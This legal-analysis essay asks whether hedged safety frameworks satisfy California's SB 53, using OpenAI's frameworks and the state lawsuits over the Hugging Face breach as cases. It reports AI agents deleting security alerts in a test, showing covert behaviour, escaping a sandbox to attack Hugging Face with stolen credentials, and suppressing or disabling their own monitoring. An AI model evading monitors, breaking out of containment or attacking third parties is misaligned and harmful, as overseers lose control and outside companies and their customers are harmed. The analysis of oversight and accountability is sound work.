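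The freedom SB 53 gives developers to choose their own approach helps much less when a developer is accused of misleading people. A city that lets restaurants set their own opening hours can still fine one that posts the wrong hours. SB 53 lets a developer write "we decide case by case whether to test a model, and we may release one untested". That would describe its approach, and nobody could accuse it of breaking a promise to test. A developer that was free to write that sentence can't easily blame the legislature if it wrote something more reassuring.

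The argument for the literal reading has a limit even under the duty to comply, because the legislature also required developers to "comply with" what they chose to put in their frameworks. If a court treated every hedge as a full exemption, that requirement would have little effect on a heavily hedged framework.

### Nike's letters and the limits of commercial speech

The US Constitution protects commercial speech less than other speech, and a state may ban misleading commercial speech entirely. If a state restricts other speech because of its content, it generally must show that the restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and most restrictions fail that test. A developer would therefore like a court to treat its framework as a contribution to public debate.

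Nike tried this after news reports in 1996 and 1997 described underpaid and abused workers in the Asian factories that made its shoes. It replied in press releases and letters to newspapers, university presidents and athletic directors. It said the workers earned on average double the local minimum wage and received free meals and health care. Marc Kasky, a California resident, sued under the Unfair Competition Law, alleging that these statements were false. Nike answered that it had been taking part in an international debate, and two lower courts agreed.

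Nike then lost four to three in the California Supreme Court in *Kasky v. Nike, Inc.* (2002). Justice Kennard, writing for the majority, considered the speaker, the intended audience and the content. Under her test, speech is commercial for consumer-protection law if a business addresses likely customers, or people such as reporters who may influence them, and makes factual statements about its own products or operations to promote sales. Nike had sent letters directly to athletic directors, who were major buyers of athletic shoes. In one letter to a newspaper, its communications director encouraged people to remember Nike's factory record "during the shopping season".

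Kennard argued for holding a company to the truth about its own conduct because the company can check the facts more easily than anyone else, and its interest in profit makes it unlikely to stop speaking under a rule against misleading people. Nike's opinions about globalization kept their full protection.

Justice Chin argued in dissent that the ruling handicapped one side of a debate, because Nike could be sued over any factual mistake while its critics had the full protection of the First Amendment. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear Nike's appeal but dismissed it in 2003 without deciding the question. California courts still rely on *Kasky*, and Go Syfert's *Kasky v. Nike, Inc* lists a 2025 state appeals court decision that cited it as authority.

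A blog post or sales presentation in which a developer describes its testing easily meets Kennard's test for commercial speech. The California Attorney General, whose office now enforces SB 53, argued in a brief supporting Kasky that advertising a company's image is also commercial speech.

The framework is a harder case, because the law requires the developer to publish it. A developer could say that it wrote the document to obey SB 53, not to sell anything. It could also point to Kennard's remark that no law had required Nike to combine facts about its factories with opinions about globalization. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to add its views about the future of AI, but some of the ten subjects call for judgment, since a developer can't set a threshold for catastrophic risk without taking a position on what is dangerous.

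A more recent precedent helps developers. California once required large social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that these reports were not commercial speech and that the requirement was probably unconstitutional. SB 53 is easier to defend because it concerns technical and organizational practices, not political categories, but a developer could reply that experts disagree about AI risk too.

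If it succeeded, that reply would threaten California's power to make developers publish frameworks at all, but it wouldn't directly support the literal reading. A court might interpret SB 53 narrowly to avoid such a large question, which could include giving hedges more weight. Developers that have publicly supported the law may not want to make that argument.

### Vitamins that "may" prevent cancer

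Durk Pearson and Sandy Shaw sold dietary supplements and wanted to make four health claims on the labels. One was "Consumption of antioxidant vitamins may reduce the risk of certain kinds of cancers". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had to approve such claims in advance, refused because it didn't find enough scientific agreement behind them. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the FDA couldn't ban a potentially misleading claim without first considering whether a disclaimer would solve the problem, and that it had to explain what its standard for scientific agreement meant (LexPlug, *Pearson v. Shalala*).

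A developer could argue from *Pearson* that the First Amendment protects qualified claims about uncertain science. That is partly right, but the label in *Pearson* already said "may", and the court still treated the claim as potentially misleading. The disclaimers it had in mind would have told people more about the evidence. *Pearson* therefore supports adding information to a hedged statement, but not the view that a hedge is always enough.

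The decision has other limits. According to *Balancing Free Speech and Consumer Protection* (2013), the court accepted that the FDA may ban a claim outright when the evidence against it outweighs the evidence for it. When the government asked for a rehearing, the D.C. Circuit (1999) pointed out that the government had never claimed the supplements threatened anyone's health or safety. California would make that kind of claim about catastrophic risk. The FDA also had to approve a health claim before a company could make it, whereas nobody approves a framework before a developer publishes it.

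*Pearson* and *Kasky* are likely to matter most when a court chooses a remedy. Kennard noted that a state may prohibit speech that actually misleads people, but may not completely ban speech that is only potentially misleading if a narrower rule would prevent the deception. If a framework includes the sentence "we may consult outside experts" and the developer has consulted them for one model in ten, a court could let the sentence stand and order the developer to add that figure. The state would have a stronger case for a penalty if a survey showed that the sentence had already misled many readers.

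A free speech argument gives a developer very little help against the duty to comply, because the penalty there is for failing to run a test, not for describing one. The US Supreme Court considered a similar problem in *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), where two newspapers named a source after promising not to. It held that the First Amendment didn't prevent the source from suing over the broken promise, partly because the newspapers had taken on the obligation themselves. A developer has less freedom than those newspapers, since SB 53 requires it to publish a framework, but the developer still decides what to promise in that framework.

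## How would each reading decide the disputes over OpenAI's frameworks?

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors the AI industry, has twice accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by not following its own framework. In February 2026 it alleged that OpenAI had released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required. In September it alleged that OpenAI had published none of the risk ratings, or "tiers", described in its newer Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI denies both allegations.

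A literal reading counts against OpenAI in the Codex dispute, because the sentence at issue has no hedge that covers the model. It mostly favors OpenAI in the dispute over tiers, where the main sentence qualifies its promise to estimate risks with "where appropriate and practicable".

### Which framework did SB 53 bind OpenAI to follow?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the version of the older document in use in February 2026, rates models in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A "High" model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and a "Critical" one creates a new kind of risk. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is far above SB 53's thresholds for catastrophic risk.

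OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework, its current SB 53 framework, on May 28, 2026. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks, and that the new document applies relevant parts of it to specific legal obligations. The announcement doesn't identify which document was OpenAI's SB 53 framework between January 1 and May 28.

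That gap matters because the duty to comply covers only the SB 53 framework. The Preparedness Framework is the obvious candidate for February, since it was public and described OpenAI's thresholds, safeguards and internal governance. OpenAI also defended its interpretation of that document in response to the allegation, and *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports no objection from the company that SB 53 covered some other text. If there was no other text, that objection would have meant admitting that OpenAI had missed the law's first deadline. But the Attorney General would still have to prove which document was the framework. The analysis of the Codex dispute below assumes it was the Preparedness Framework.

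For models released after May 28, OpenAI can argue that only the newer framework binds it. The two documents overlap, but a rating has fewer consequences under the newer one.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Model can automate cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets | High | Tier 2 |
| Model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems by itself | Critical | Tier 3 |
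| Model can help a novice make a known biological or chemical threat | High | Tier 2 |
| Model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new biological threat | Critical | Tier 3 |
| Loss of human control over a model | No rating, but research on several related abilities | Three tiers, mostly "exploratory" |
| What a rating triggers | Listed safeguards at High, and a halt in development at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate ones | No safeguards listed by tier, but a general promise to reduce risk to acceptable levels |

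The definitions in the first four rows are nearly identical in wording in both documents. The newer framework omits the sentence at the center of the Codex dispute, so a critic of a similar release today would have trouble making the same compliance claim. The critic could cite OpenAI's statement that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices". A court might read that statement as making both documents part of the SB 53 framework, although OpenAI also says the Preparedness Framework covers practices that go beyond what the law requires.

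### The sentence about misalignment safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no definitive proof that the model reached the High threshold but couldn't rule it out.

In the Preparedness Framework, a table lists the safeguards for each threshold. The entry for High cybersecurity includes this one, with a reference to an appendix left out:

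> "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment ... for large-scale internal deployment"

A misaligned model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving the staff who supervise it. The safeguard concerns OpenAI's own use of the model, because a model that is good at hacking could disable the company's controls from inside.

OpenAI's defense relies on the next column, which describes the risk. It says that "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model that could get around sandboxes or monitoring could compromise OpenAI's ability to track all other risks. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for something like a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI says this condition also applies to the safeguard. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, so it concluded that the model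 didn't need the misalignment safeguards.

The Midas Project rejected that interpretation and argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

The text favors the critics. In the safeguards column, OpenAI limits the misuse safeguards to "external deployment" and the misalignment safeguards to "large-scale internal deployment". It evidently knew how to put a condition on a safeguard, but it didn't list autonomy as a condition in that column. Justice Marshall reasoned the same way about the meatpackers' consent decree.

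The appendix on misalignment safeguards helps OpenAI even less. It allows the company to meet the standard by establishing at least one of five claims about the model, including "Lack of Autonomous Capability". If the requirement never applied to models without autonomy, OpenAI would have had little reason to list a lack of autonomy as a way of satisfying it.

OpenAI's best textual reply comes from a separate table about areas it is still researching. The entry on long-range autonomy calls for a misalignment safeguards report if a model has High capabilities in any of the three rated areas, which suggests that OpenAI thought of autonomy and misalignment safeguards together. The entry might also seem redundant if every High cybersecurity model already needed those safeguards, but it would still matter for biology and self-improvement, for which the main table lists none at the High level.

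OpenAI could also point out that it headed the safeguards column "guidelines" and called the safeguards in the appendix "illustrative". Those words give it some freedom to choose different protections. They would help more if OpenAI had said that it chose different protections against misalignment, but it says the framework required none.

### How autonomous was GPT-5.3-Codex?

In practice, the two interpretations differ in how sure OpenAI had to be. On its own interpretation, OpenAI had to judge that the model lacked long-range autonomy, while on the critics' interpretation it had to establish this as a safeguard claim. The appendix suggests doing so with evaluations that "show the model cannot act autonomously".

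OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no "robust evaluations and thresholding" for long-range autonomy and used other tests as proxies. Its spokesperson told Nolan that the model hadn't demonstrated long-range autonomy on those tests and that internal experts agreed, including the Safety Advisory Group (the OpenAI leaders who oversee the Preparedness Framework). The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

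The system card contains evidence for both sides. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. In one scenario, its intrusion set off alerts that initially stopped it from finishing. It then found a key in a log, used it to get into the alert system and deleted the alerts. OpenAI fixed the weakness, and the model's later attempts failed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model kept making progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours.

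On the other side, the model solved none of the realistic attacks set by the security lab Irregular, which required planning over many stages. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found low but not zero rates of covert behavior. Apollo also warned that the model's growing ability to sabotage AI research might weaken "safety arguments that rely primarily on inability", and OpenAI's argument about autonomy is one of these.

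This evidence makes it hard to say that OpenAI had established that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, though it doesn't prove that the model had it. OpenAI also assumed that the model had High cybersecurity capability because it couldn't rule that out, but concluded that the model lacked long-range autonomy even though it couldn't measure it well.

The appendix gave OpenAI other ways to meet the standard, such as reliable oversight. OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex for five months, but it reviewed the model's actions only after they happened. It conceded in the system card that this didn't prevent harm "in the way that would be adequate for a Safeguards Report" on internal deployment. But it thought the monitoring suggested that the model had little tendency toward misalignment, so it might have tried to meet the standard on that basis.

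### What could a clarification do?

OpenAI wrote in the system card it published with the model that it had "recently realized" that the dispute's central sentence was ambiguous and "could give the impression" that any internal deployment of a High cybersecurity model needed the safeguards. It promised to make its intended meaning more explicit in future versions.

The note's effect on the duty to comply depends on whether OpenAI was explaining its rule or changing it. If it was explaining the rule, the note is fairly weak evidence of what the company had meant, because OpenAI wrote it when it already had a reason to prefer the narrower meaning. Calling the sentence ambiguous also gives a court a reason to apply the contract rule that unclear wording counts against its author.

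If OpenAI materially changed the rule on February 5, SB 53 gave it 30 days, until March 7, to publish the new version and a justification. A note in a system card isn't a new version of the framework. In August, months after that deadline, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its Astra model had come close to the Critical level for cybersecurity.

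A change on February 5 also wouldn't excuse earlier conduct. If many of OpenAI's staff were using the model in January, they were doing so while the published framework contained the requirement without the note.

A clarification is more useful against a claim of deception, because it can correct what readers believe from then on. The note was direct, and OpenAI put it next to an admission that its monitoring fell short, but it was near the end of a long technical document. In the document's introduction, OpenAI described the launch as its first at the High level, "activating the associated safeguards". A reader who stopped there could easily conclude that every safeguard in the table was in place. In *Cyber Safety*, a page for software developers, OpenAI likewise says that the High rating "requires additional safeguards" and then describes protections against misuse by customers.

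The note also helps OpenAI with SB 53's good-faith exception, because a company trying to hide a missing safeguard would be unlikely to volunteer that its monitoring was inadequate. To use the exception for the original sentence, OpenAI would have to show that it had honestly intended the autonomy condition and that its wording was reasonable. Internal drafts from 2025 might show whether it had that intent.

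### Deciding the Codex dispute

On a literal reading, the requirement applied to GPT-5.3-Codex if OpenAI used the model internally on a large scale, a phrase the framework doesn't define. A literal reader has no reason to move the autonomy condition from one column to another. OpenAI would then need to show that it met the standard. It might succeed with the proxy tests and its experts' judgment, because the appendix lists only "potential" ways of assessing a safeguard. But it would have needed to make that case when it deployed the model, normally in a Safeguards Report for the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's admission about its monitoring and its position that the requirement didn't apply suggest that it had no such report on misalignment.

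An even stricter literalist might excuse OpenAI entirely. Months before the dispute, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) concluded that *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. The framework's governance rules support this conclusion, since they let OpenAI's leadership make all final decisions, "including accepting any residual risks". But OpenAI also writes that High systems "must have safeguards" that sufficiently minimize the associated risk before deployment. It is more natural to read the leadership's power as deciding whether the safeguards are good enough than as permission to skip them. OpenAI gives the Safety Advisory Group the final word when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, but the framework has no similar rule for unclear safeguards.

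The net-impression reading gives OpenAI's argument a better chance at first, because it considers the neighboring column. Someone who reads the whole row learns that autonomy is part of what makes a misaligned hacker dangerous. But most people who want to know what OpenAI has to do would look in the safeguards column and see the word "require". On the day of the release, Fortune (2026) wrote that under the framework, OpenAI wouldn't release a High model without first implementing safeguards.

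In April 2025, before anyone had taken a side in the dispute, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, summarized the new version for readers interested in AI safety. The post listed misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment among the consequences of a High cybersecurity rating, followed by the word "probably". So at least one careful reader took the critics' meaning from the text but wasn't certain of it. OpenAI has since conceded that the wording could give that impression. The FTC's rule requires only a significant minority of such readers, so the sentence was probably misleading until OpenAI clarified it. If so, OpenAI's main defense under SB 53's ban on misleading statements is the good-faith exception.

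On the duty to comply, the whole document most reasonably means that High cybersecurity models in large-scale internal use need misalignment safeguards, and that OpenAI can meet the standard by showing that the model lacks autonomy. OpenAI therefore probably loses under both readings on the public facts. The readings would differ if OpenAI's files contained a proper report that relied on the proxy tests. A literal reader could accept that report, but a net-impression reader would expect a test that could show whether the model was autonomous, and OpenAI has acknowledged that it didn't have a robust one.

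The safeguard came up again in July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke out of a testing environment. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. The incident is a good reason to care about the safeguard, but it doesn't show how autonomous GPT-5.3-Codex was in February.

### The missing risk tiers

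The dispute over tiers involves three releases: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June 2026, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that none of their system cards mentioned the tiers. The Midas Project alleged at least three violations. If a court agreed and counted each release once, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

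OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance with SB 53. It repeated that the Preparedness Framework was its foundation and said the newer framework "explains how those safety and security practices align with specific regulatory requirements". OpenAI had published ratings for these models under the Preparedness Framework, and its reply suggests that it considers those ratings enough.

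Forlini describes the Frontier Governance Framework as committing OpenAI to assign every model a tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The text is weaker than that. It contains no tier table for harmful manipulation, so OpenAI had no tier to assign there. For the other categories, OpenAI writes, "We estimate systemic risks where appropriate and practicable using risk tiers". ("Systemic" is its term for the risks covered by either California or EU law.)

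Other sentences make the use of tiers sound routine. OpenAI writes that when it decides whether to accept a model's remaining risk, "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". It also says that it uses the cyber tiers "for decision-making" and that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm for CBRN, cyber offense and loss of control. These statements are unhedged, but they don't commit OpenAI to publishing a tier.

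In its section on model reporting, OpenAI writes that it documents the results of its risk assessments in a report for each model, and that this is the transparency report SB 53 requires it to publish. It adds that it will "publish details of these assessments in system cards or in other reporting". That is a firm promise to publish something about the results, but it doesn't specify which details or where.

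OpenAI made more specific promises about its older ratings. The Preparedness Framework commits it to publishing capability evaluations for every rated area, along with its reasons for deploying a major model. OpenAI also promised in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* to keep publishing its findings with each frontier release. Someone familiar with that practice could reasonably expect OpenAI to publish the new tiers too.

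### The separate duty to report results

OpenAI can't use hedged language to avoid SB 53's separate duty to summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results in a transparency report. But that duty doesn't mention tiers and applies only to assessments the developer has carried out.

OpenAI released three models, so it must have accepted the remaining risk from each. OpenAI says it reviews the tiers for every category before accepting that risk. If the review produced a result, the transparency report should have summarized it, and if there was no review, OpenAI didn't follow the procedure in its framework.

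OpenAI could reasonably answer that reviewing the tiers might mean consulting the tables without choosing a tier, or that a summary can give a result without naming the tier. The second answer works well for cybersecurity. OpenAI rated Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, and the definition of Critical is almost identical to that of Tier 3, so anyone who compares the two documents can work out the missing label.

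It works less well for loss of control. The Midas Project argues that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment of that risk, and there is indeed no rating with that name. But OpenAI does rate AI self-improvement under the older framework, partly because it could threaten human control. OpenAI also studies whether models can deliberately underperform on tests, copy themselves or undermine safeguards, and the GPT-5.3-Codex card reported Apollo's findings on some of these abilities. If the later models' reports contained similar results, OpenAI could say it had summarized part of a loss-of-control assessment under other headings, though a reader still couldn't convert those results into a tier.

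### Were the tiers appropriate, practicable or merely exploratory?

The hedge "where appropriate and practicable" gives OpenAI little excuse for not assigning a cybersecurity tier. OpenAI had already compared Astra with nearly the same definition, so assigning a tier was clearly practicable, and there is no obvious reason it would be inappropriate. Only one of the three readings of "where appropriate", the one that makes the developer's judgment final, would clearly excuse OpenAI from estimating a tier.

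The hedge is more convincing for loss of control. A Tier 2 model can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests, including tests that monitor its written reasoning. A model with that ability might hide it, so OpenAI could honestly conclude that it had no practicable way to assign a tier, but it would have to consider the question first. OpenAI also says it currently estimates how severe and probable these harms are, so it should have some result to summarize even if it can't choose a tier.

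OpenAI calls the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory", except for those concerning self-improvement, and warns that they "may evolve substantially". Readers learn from this that the definitions may change, but not that OpenAI might release models without using them. Calling the tiers exploratory still implies that they are in use, and in the same passage OpenAI writes that it has "established a tier system".

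### Deciding the dispute over tiers

The results depend on the category. The table considers whether the absence of a published tier violates the framework or misleads its readers.

| Category | Literal reading | Net-impression reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offense | No violation, because no sentence promises to publish a tier | Probably not misleading on a material point, because the Critical rating gives readers the same information |
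| CBRN | No violation, for the same reason | Depends on whether the published biological and chemical ratings gave readers equivalent information |
| Harmful manipulation | No violation, because the framework has no tier table | Probably not misleading, because OpenAI discloses that its method is undeveloped |
| Loss of control | No violation over the tier itself, but a violation if OpenAI published no results at all | Probably misleading, because readers would expect a rating and have no substitute for it |

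The readings differ most clearly on loss of control. Suppose the report on one of the models contains two pages of results from deception tests but no overall conclusion. On the literal reading, those pages would count as "details" of the assessment, and OpenAI would be safe. OpenAI would be vulnerable on the net-impression reading, because someone who had read the tier table would expect to learn whether the model could reliably evade monitoring, and two pages of test scores might not answer that.

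Forlini treats a tier in each category as a commitment when describing the framework, which is some evidence of that expectation. But the article was about the Midas Project's complaint, which may have influenced the description. A survey of people who hadn't heard of the dispute would be better evidence.

The duty to comply is harder to use against OpenAI here than the ban on misleading statements. If OpenAI reviewed the tiers privately and published meaningful results, it did what the most natural reading of its framework requires, even if many readers expected a label. If it never used the loss-of-control tiers, it would have trouble defending itself under either reading, because the sentence about reviewing the tiers for each category is unhedged.

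### The missing facts and the Attorney General's response

The public record doesn't show whether OpenAI privately assigned tiers to the three models, or how widely its staff used GPT-5.3-Codex before the release. California may already have some of the answers. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), large developers must send risk assessments about their use of models to the California Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify. Those filings could show whether OpenAI considered misalignment in its own use of GPT-5.3-Codex, and whether it later used the loss-of-control tiers.

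The Attorney General's office responded to the Codex allegation by telling Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI transparency and safety, but wouldn't confirm or deny any investigation. At the end of September 2026, it announced that it had subpoenaed OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) linked the subpoena to a formal investigation of the incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and said the office was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law. California sued OpenAI on November 15, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not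 the Wild West* (2026).

Investigators know what records to ask for, because OpenAI promised to keep them. The Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to documenting the reports the Safety Advisory Group receives, the group's decisions and its reasons. In the newer framework, OpenAI says it documents why it considers each model's remaining risk acceptable. If OpenAI kept those promises, its files should show whether anyone assessed misalignment before the large-scale use of GPT-5.3-Codex, and whether anyone consulted the loss-of-control tiers before Astra's release.

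## What have state attorneys general alleged about AI safety statements?

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over an attack that OpenAI's models carried out in July on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how closely it monitored its models and how securely it tested them. Florida and eight other states have also sued over OpenAI's safety claims, mostly those about ChatGPT. The complaints contain only one side's allegations, but they show which statements prosecutors consider misleading and which laws they prefer to use.

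### The attack on Hugging Face

According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI switched off the safety filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks so that it could accurately measure their hacking ability. It ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was an internal service that fetched software libraries. The models exploited an unknown flaw in that service, then moved through OpenAI's research network to a computer with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test and broke in using stolen credentials.

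The attack involved about 700 AI agents and lasted roughly two and a half days, according to the state's account in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its own, and found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

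For a deception claim, OpenAI's delay in noticing the attack matters more than the break-in itself. A company can describe its sandbox honestly and still miss a flaw that nobody knew about. A claim that OpenAI watches its experiments closely is harder to reconcile with its failure to notice an attack for days.

### The statements California challenges

California Attorney General Rob Bonta is suing OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance provisions. The Unfair Competition Law claim depends at least partly on what OpenAI told the public. The public nuisance claim concerns interference with rights that a whole community shares, so it doesn't depend on OpenAI's statements.

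The California Attorney General alleges in the complaint that OpenAI assured customers and the public that it had "robust monitoring of its models" and that its sandboxes were strong enough to stop models from breaking out. He alleges that OpenAI also said its experimental testing took place "under strict control and with constant oversight". He claims that the company actually removed protections during experiments, broke its own internal policies and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped.

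Those descriptions are the state's summaries of what OpenAI said, not quotations. They describe the impression that readers supposedly received, which the state has to prove. OpenAI's lawyers will want to check the original sentences for hedges. The complaint's opening also mentions assurances of "appropriate safeguards", which resembles a sentence in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, "OpenAI implements appropriate safety mitigations". But OpenAI has probably written something similar in many places, so the resemblance doesn't show that the state is relying on that framework.

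California's lawsuit against OpenAI seems to involve the older Preparedness Framework. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news article, reports an allegation that OpenAI failed to implement the continuous, robust monitoring that the framework called for. The state could use this allegation to argue that the framework itself misled people, or as evidence that OpenAI's other assurances were untrue.

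If the monitoring passage comes from the framework's appendix on misalignment safeguards, OpenAI can defend itself on a literal reading, because the appendix called its safeguards "illustrative" and allowed other ways to meet the standard. But an ordinary reader told that OpenAI's safety plan included robust monitoring would probably not expect the company to treat monitoring as optional while testing models' hacking skills with the filters off.

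### How much would a hedge have helped?

Suppose a developer has the experience California attributes to OpenAI. Its models have escaped from tests before, and its monitoring then misses an attack that lasts more than two days. The sentences in this table are invented.

| What the developer had written | Literal reading | Net-impression reading |
|---|---|---|
| "We monitor our experiments continuously" | True if the monitoring was running, even though it missed the attack | Probably misleading, because readers would expect the monitoring to notice hundreds of agents attacking another company |
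| "We monitor our experiments where appropriate" | True unless the developer thought monitoring was appropriate and skipped it | Probably misleading if nobody was watching, because readers would expect monitoring in a hacking test above all |
| "We aim to keep models inside secure test environments" | True if the developer had that aim | Depends on whether it acted on the earlier escapes |
| "A model may escape from a test environment" | True | Probably misleading if the developer knew that its own models had escaped and hadn't disclosed it |

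The first sentence contains no hedge, but its literal and net-impression readings still differ. "Monitor" can mean just that a system records what happens, while most readers would assume that someone or something responds to what it records. California will therefore have to argue about the meaning of unhedged words as well as hedges, even if OpenAI's assurances turn out to be firm.

### Eighty incidents and twenty-seven disclosures

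According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had made only 27 of them public. This may be the state's clearest example of deception by omission. If OpenAI presented the 27 as a complete list, readers would have missed about two-thirds of the incidents. It would have a better defense if it presented them as examples or used a narrower definition of an incident in public. The numbers alone don't show which it did.

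Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI also voluntarily disclosed in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Bonta cites that disclosure against OpenAI. It should still help the company with anyone who read its safety statements afterward, because those readers could learn that the monitoring had a serious weakness, but not with people who had relied on the earlier assurances.

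### OpenAI's response

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to "single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. Pusateri said that since the attack, OpenAI has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against the company's instructions or goals. According to Xinhua, OpenAI had also said it was building more isolated test environments and tightening restrictions on internet access.

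These steps could persuade a judge that OpenAI needs less supervision in the future, but they don't answer the allegation that its statements before July were misleading. The point about other labs helps OpenAI only slightly more. If specialists all knew that models sometimes escape from sandboxes, OpenAI could argue that they had discounted its assurances. However, California law also protects ordinary readers who lack a specialist's knowledge.

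Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on November 22, writing that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

### Florida's complaint about a missing warning

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, seven weeks before OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) cites the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and alleges that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe, reliable and trustworthy when it was none of these. PPC Land (2026) reports that the complaint has ten counts, including negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation. On September 28 the state asked the court for a temporary injunction, according to Digital Policy Alert.

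Some of the statements Florida challenges are very general. OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" is much like the corporate commitments the Ninth Circuit excused in the Alphabet case. Altman promoted GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", which a court could easily dismiss as puffery.

Florida can draw more evidence from the advertisements. One campaign showed ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm by diagnosing crop problems and keeping business records. Florida objects that ads like this "do not disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong".

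So Florida is complaining that OpenAI left out a hedge. A warning that ChatGPT makes mistakes would have told customers something true and useful, as "our tests may miss some dangerous abilities" does in a framework. Even with a brief warning, the ad might still mislead customers if everything else in it showed ChatGPT getting things right. If OpenAI gives the warning only inside the app, the dispute resembles the packaging cases, with the ad as the front label.

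### Eight more states

On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits that share long identical passages. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe the main charge as making unfounded safety claims about products that were harmful. The states emphasize children, suicide and dangerous medical advice. They also cite the Hugging Face attack, and Iowa includes a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

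The eight states accuse OpenAI of putting up a façade of safety, partly through an unfulfilled pledge to devote a larger share of its computing power to safety research. This pledge is the item on Bernard and Hendrix's list that most resembles a commitment in a framework. Unlike a claim that safety is at the core of a company's mission, it can be measured, because a court can find out how much computing power the company used for safety research.

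Counting Florida's, nine state courts will consider many of the same claims under different statutes. They could disagree about what the same statement conveys.

### Fifteen attorneys general and Alabama's subpoena

In August, before most of the lawsuits, 15 attorneys general led by Iowa's Brenna Bird wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack. They asked the company to preserve its records, not punish whistleblowers, and stop the kind of test that had led to the attack until it showed it could run one safely. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) announced the letter and said OpenAI "may have violated" consumer-protection and data-privacy laws.

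Bird also accused OpenAI of being vague in its public response and said it had "downplayed the severity of this breach." Vagueness right after an incident can be honest, because a company may not yet know what happened. It becomes a problem once the company finds out and still writes as if it didn't know, as Facebook's shareholders alleged over Cambridge Analytica.

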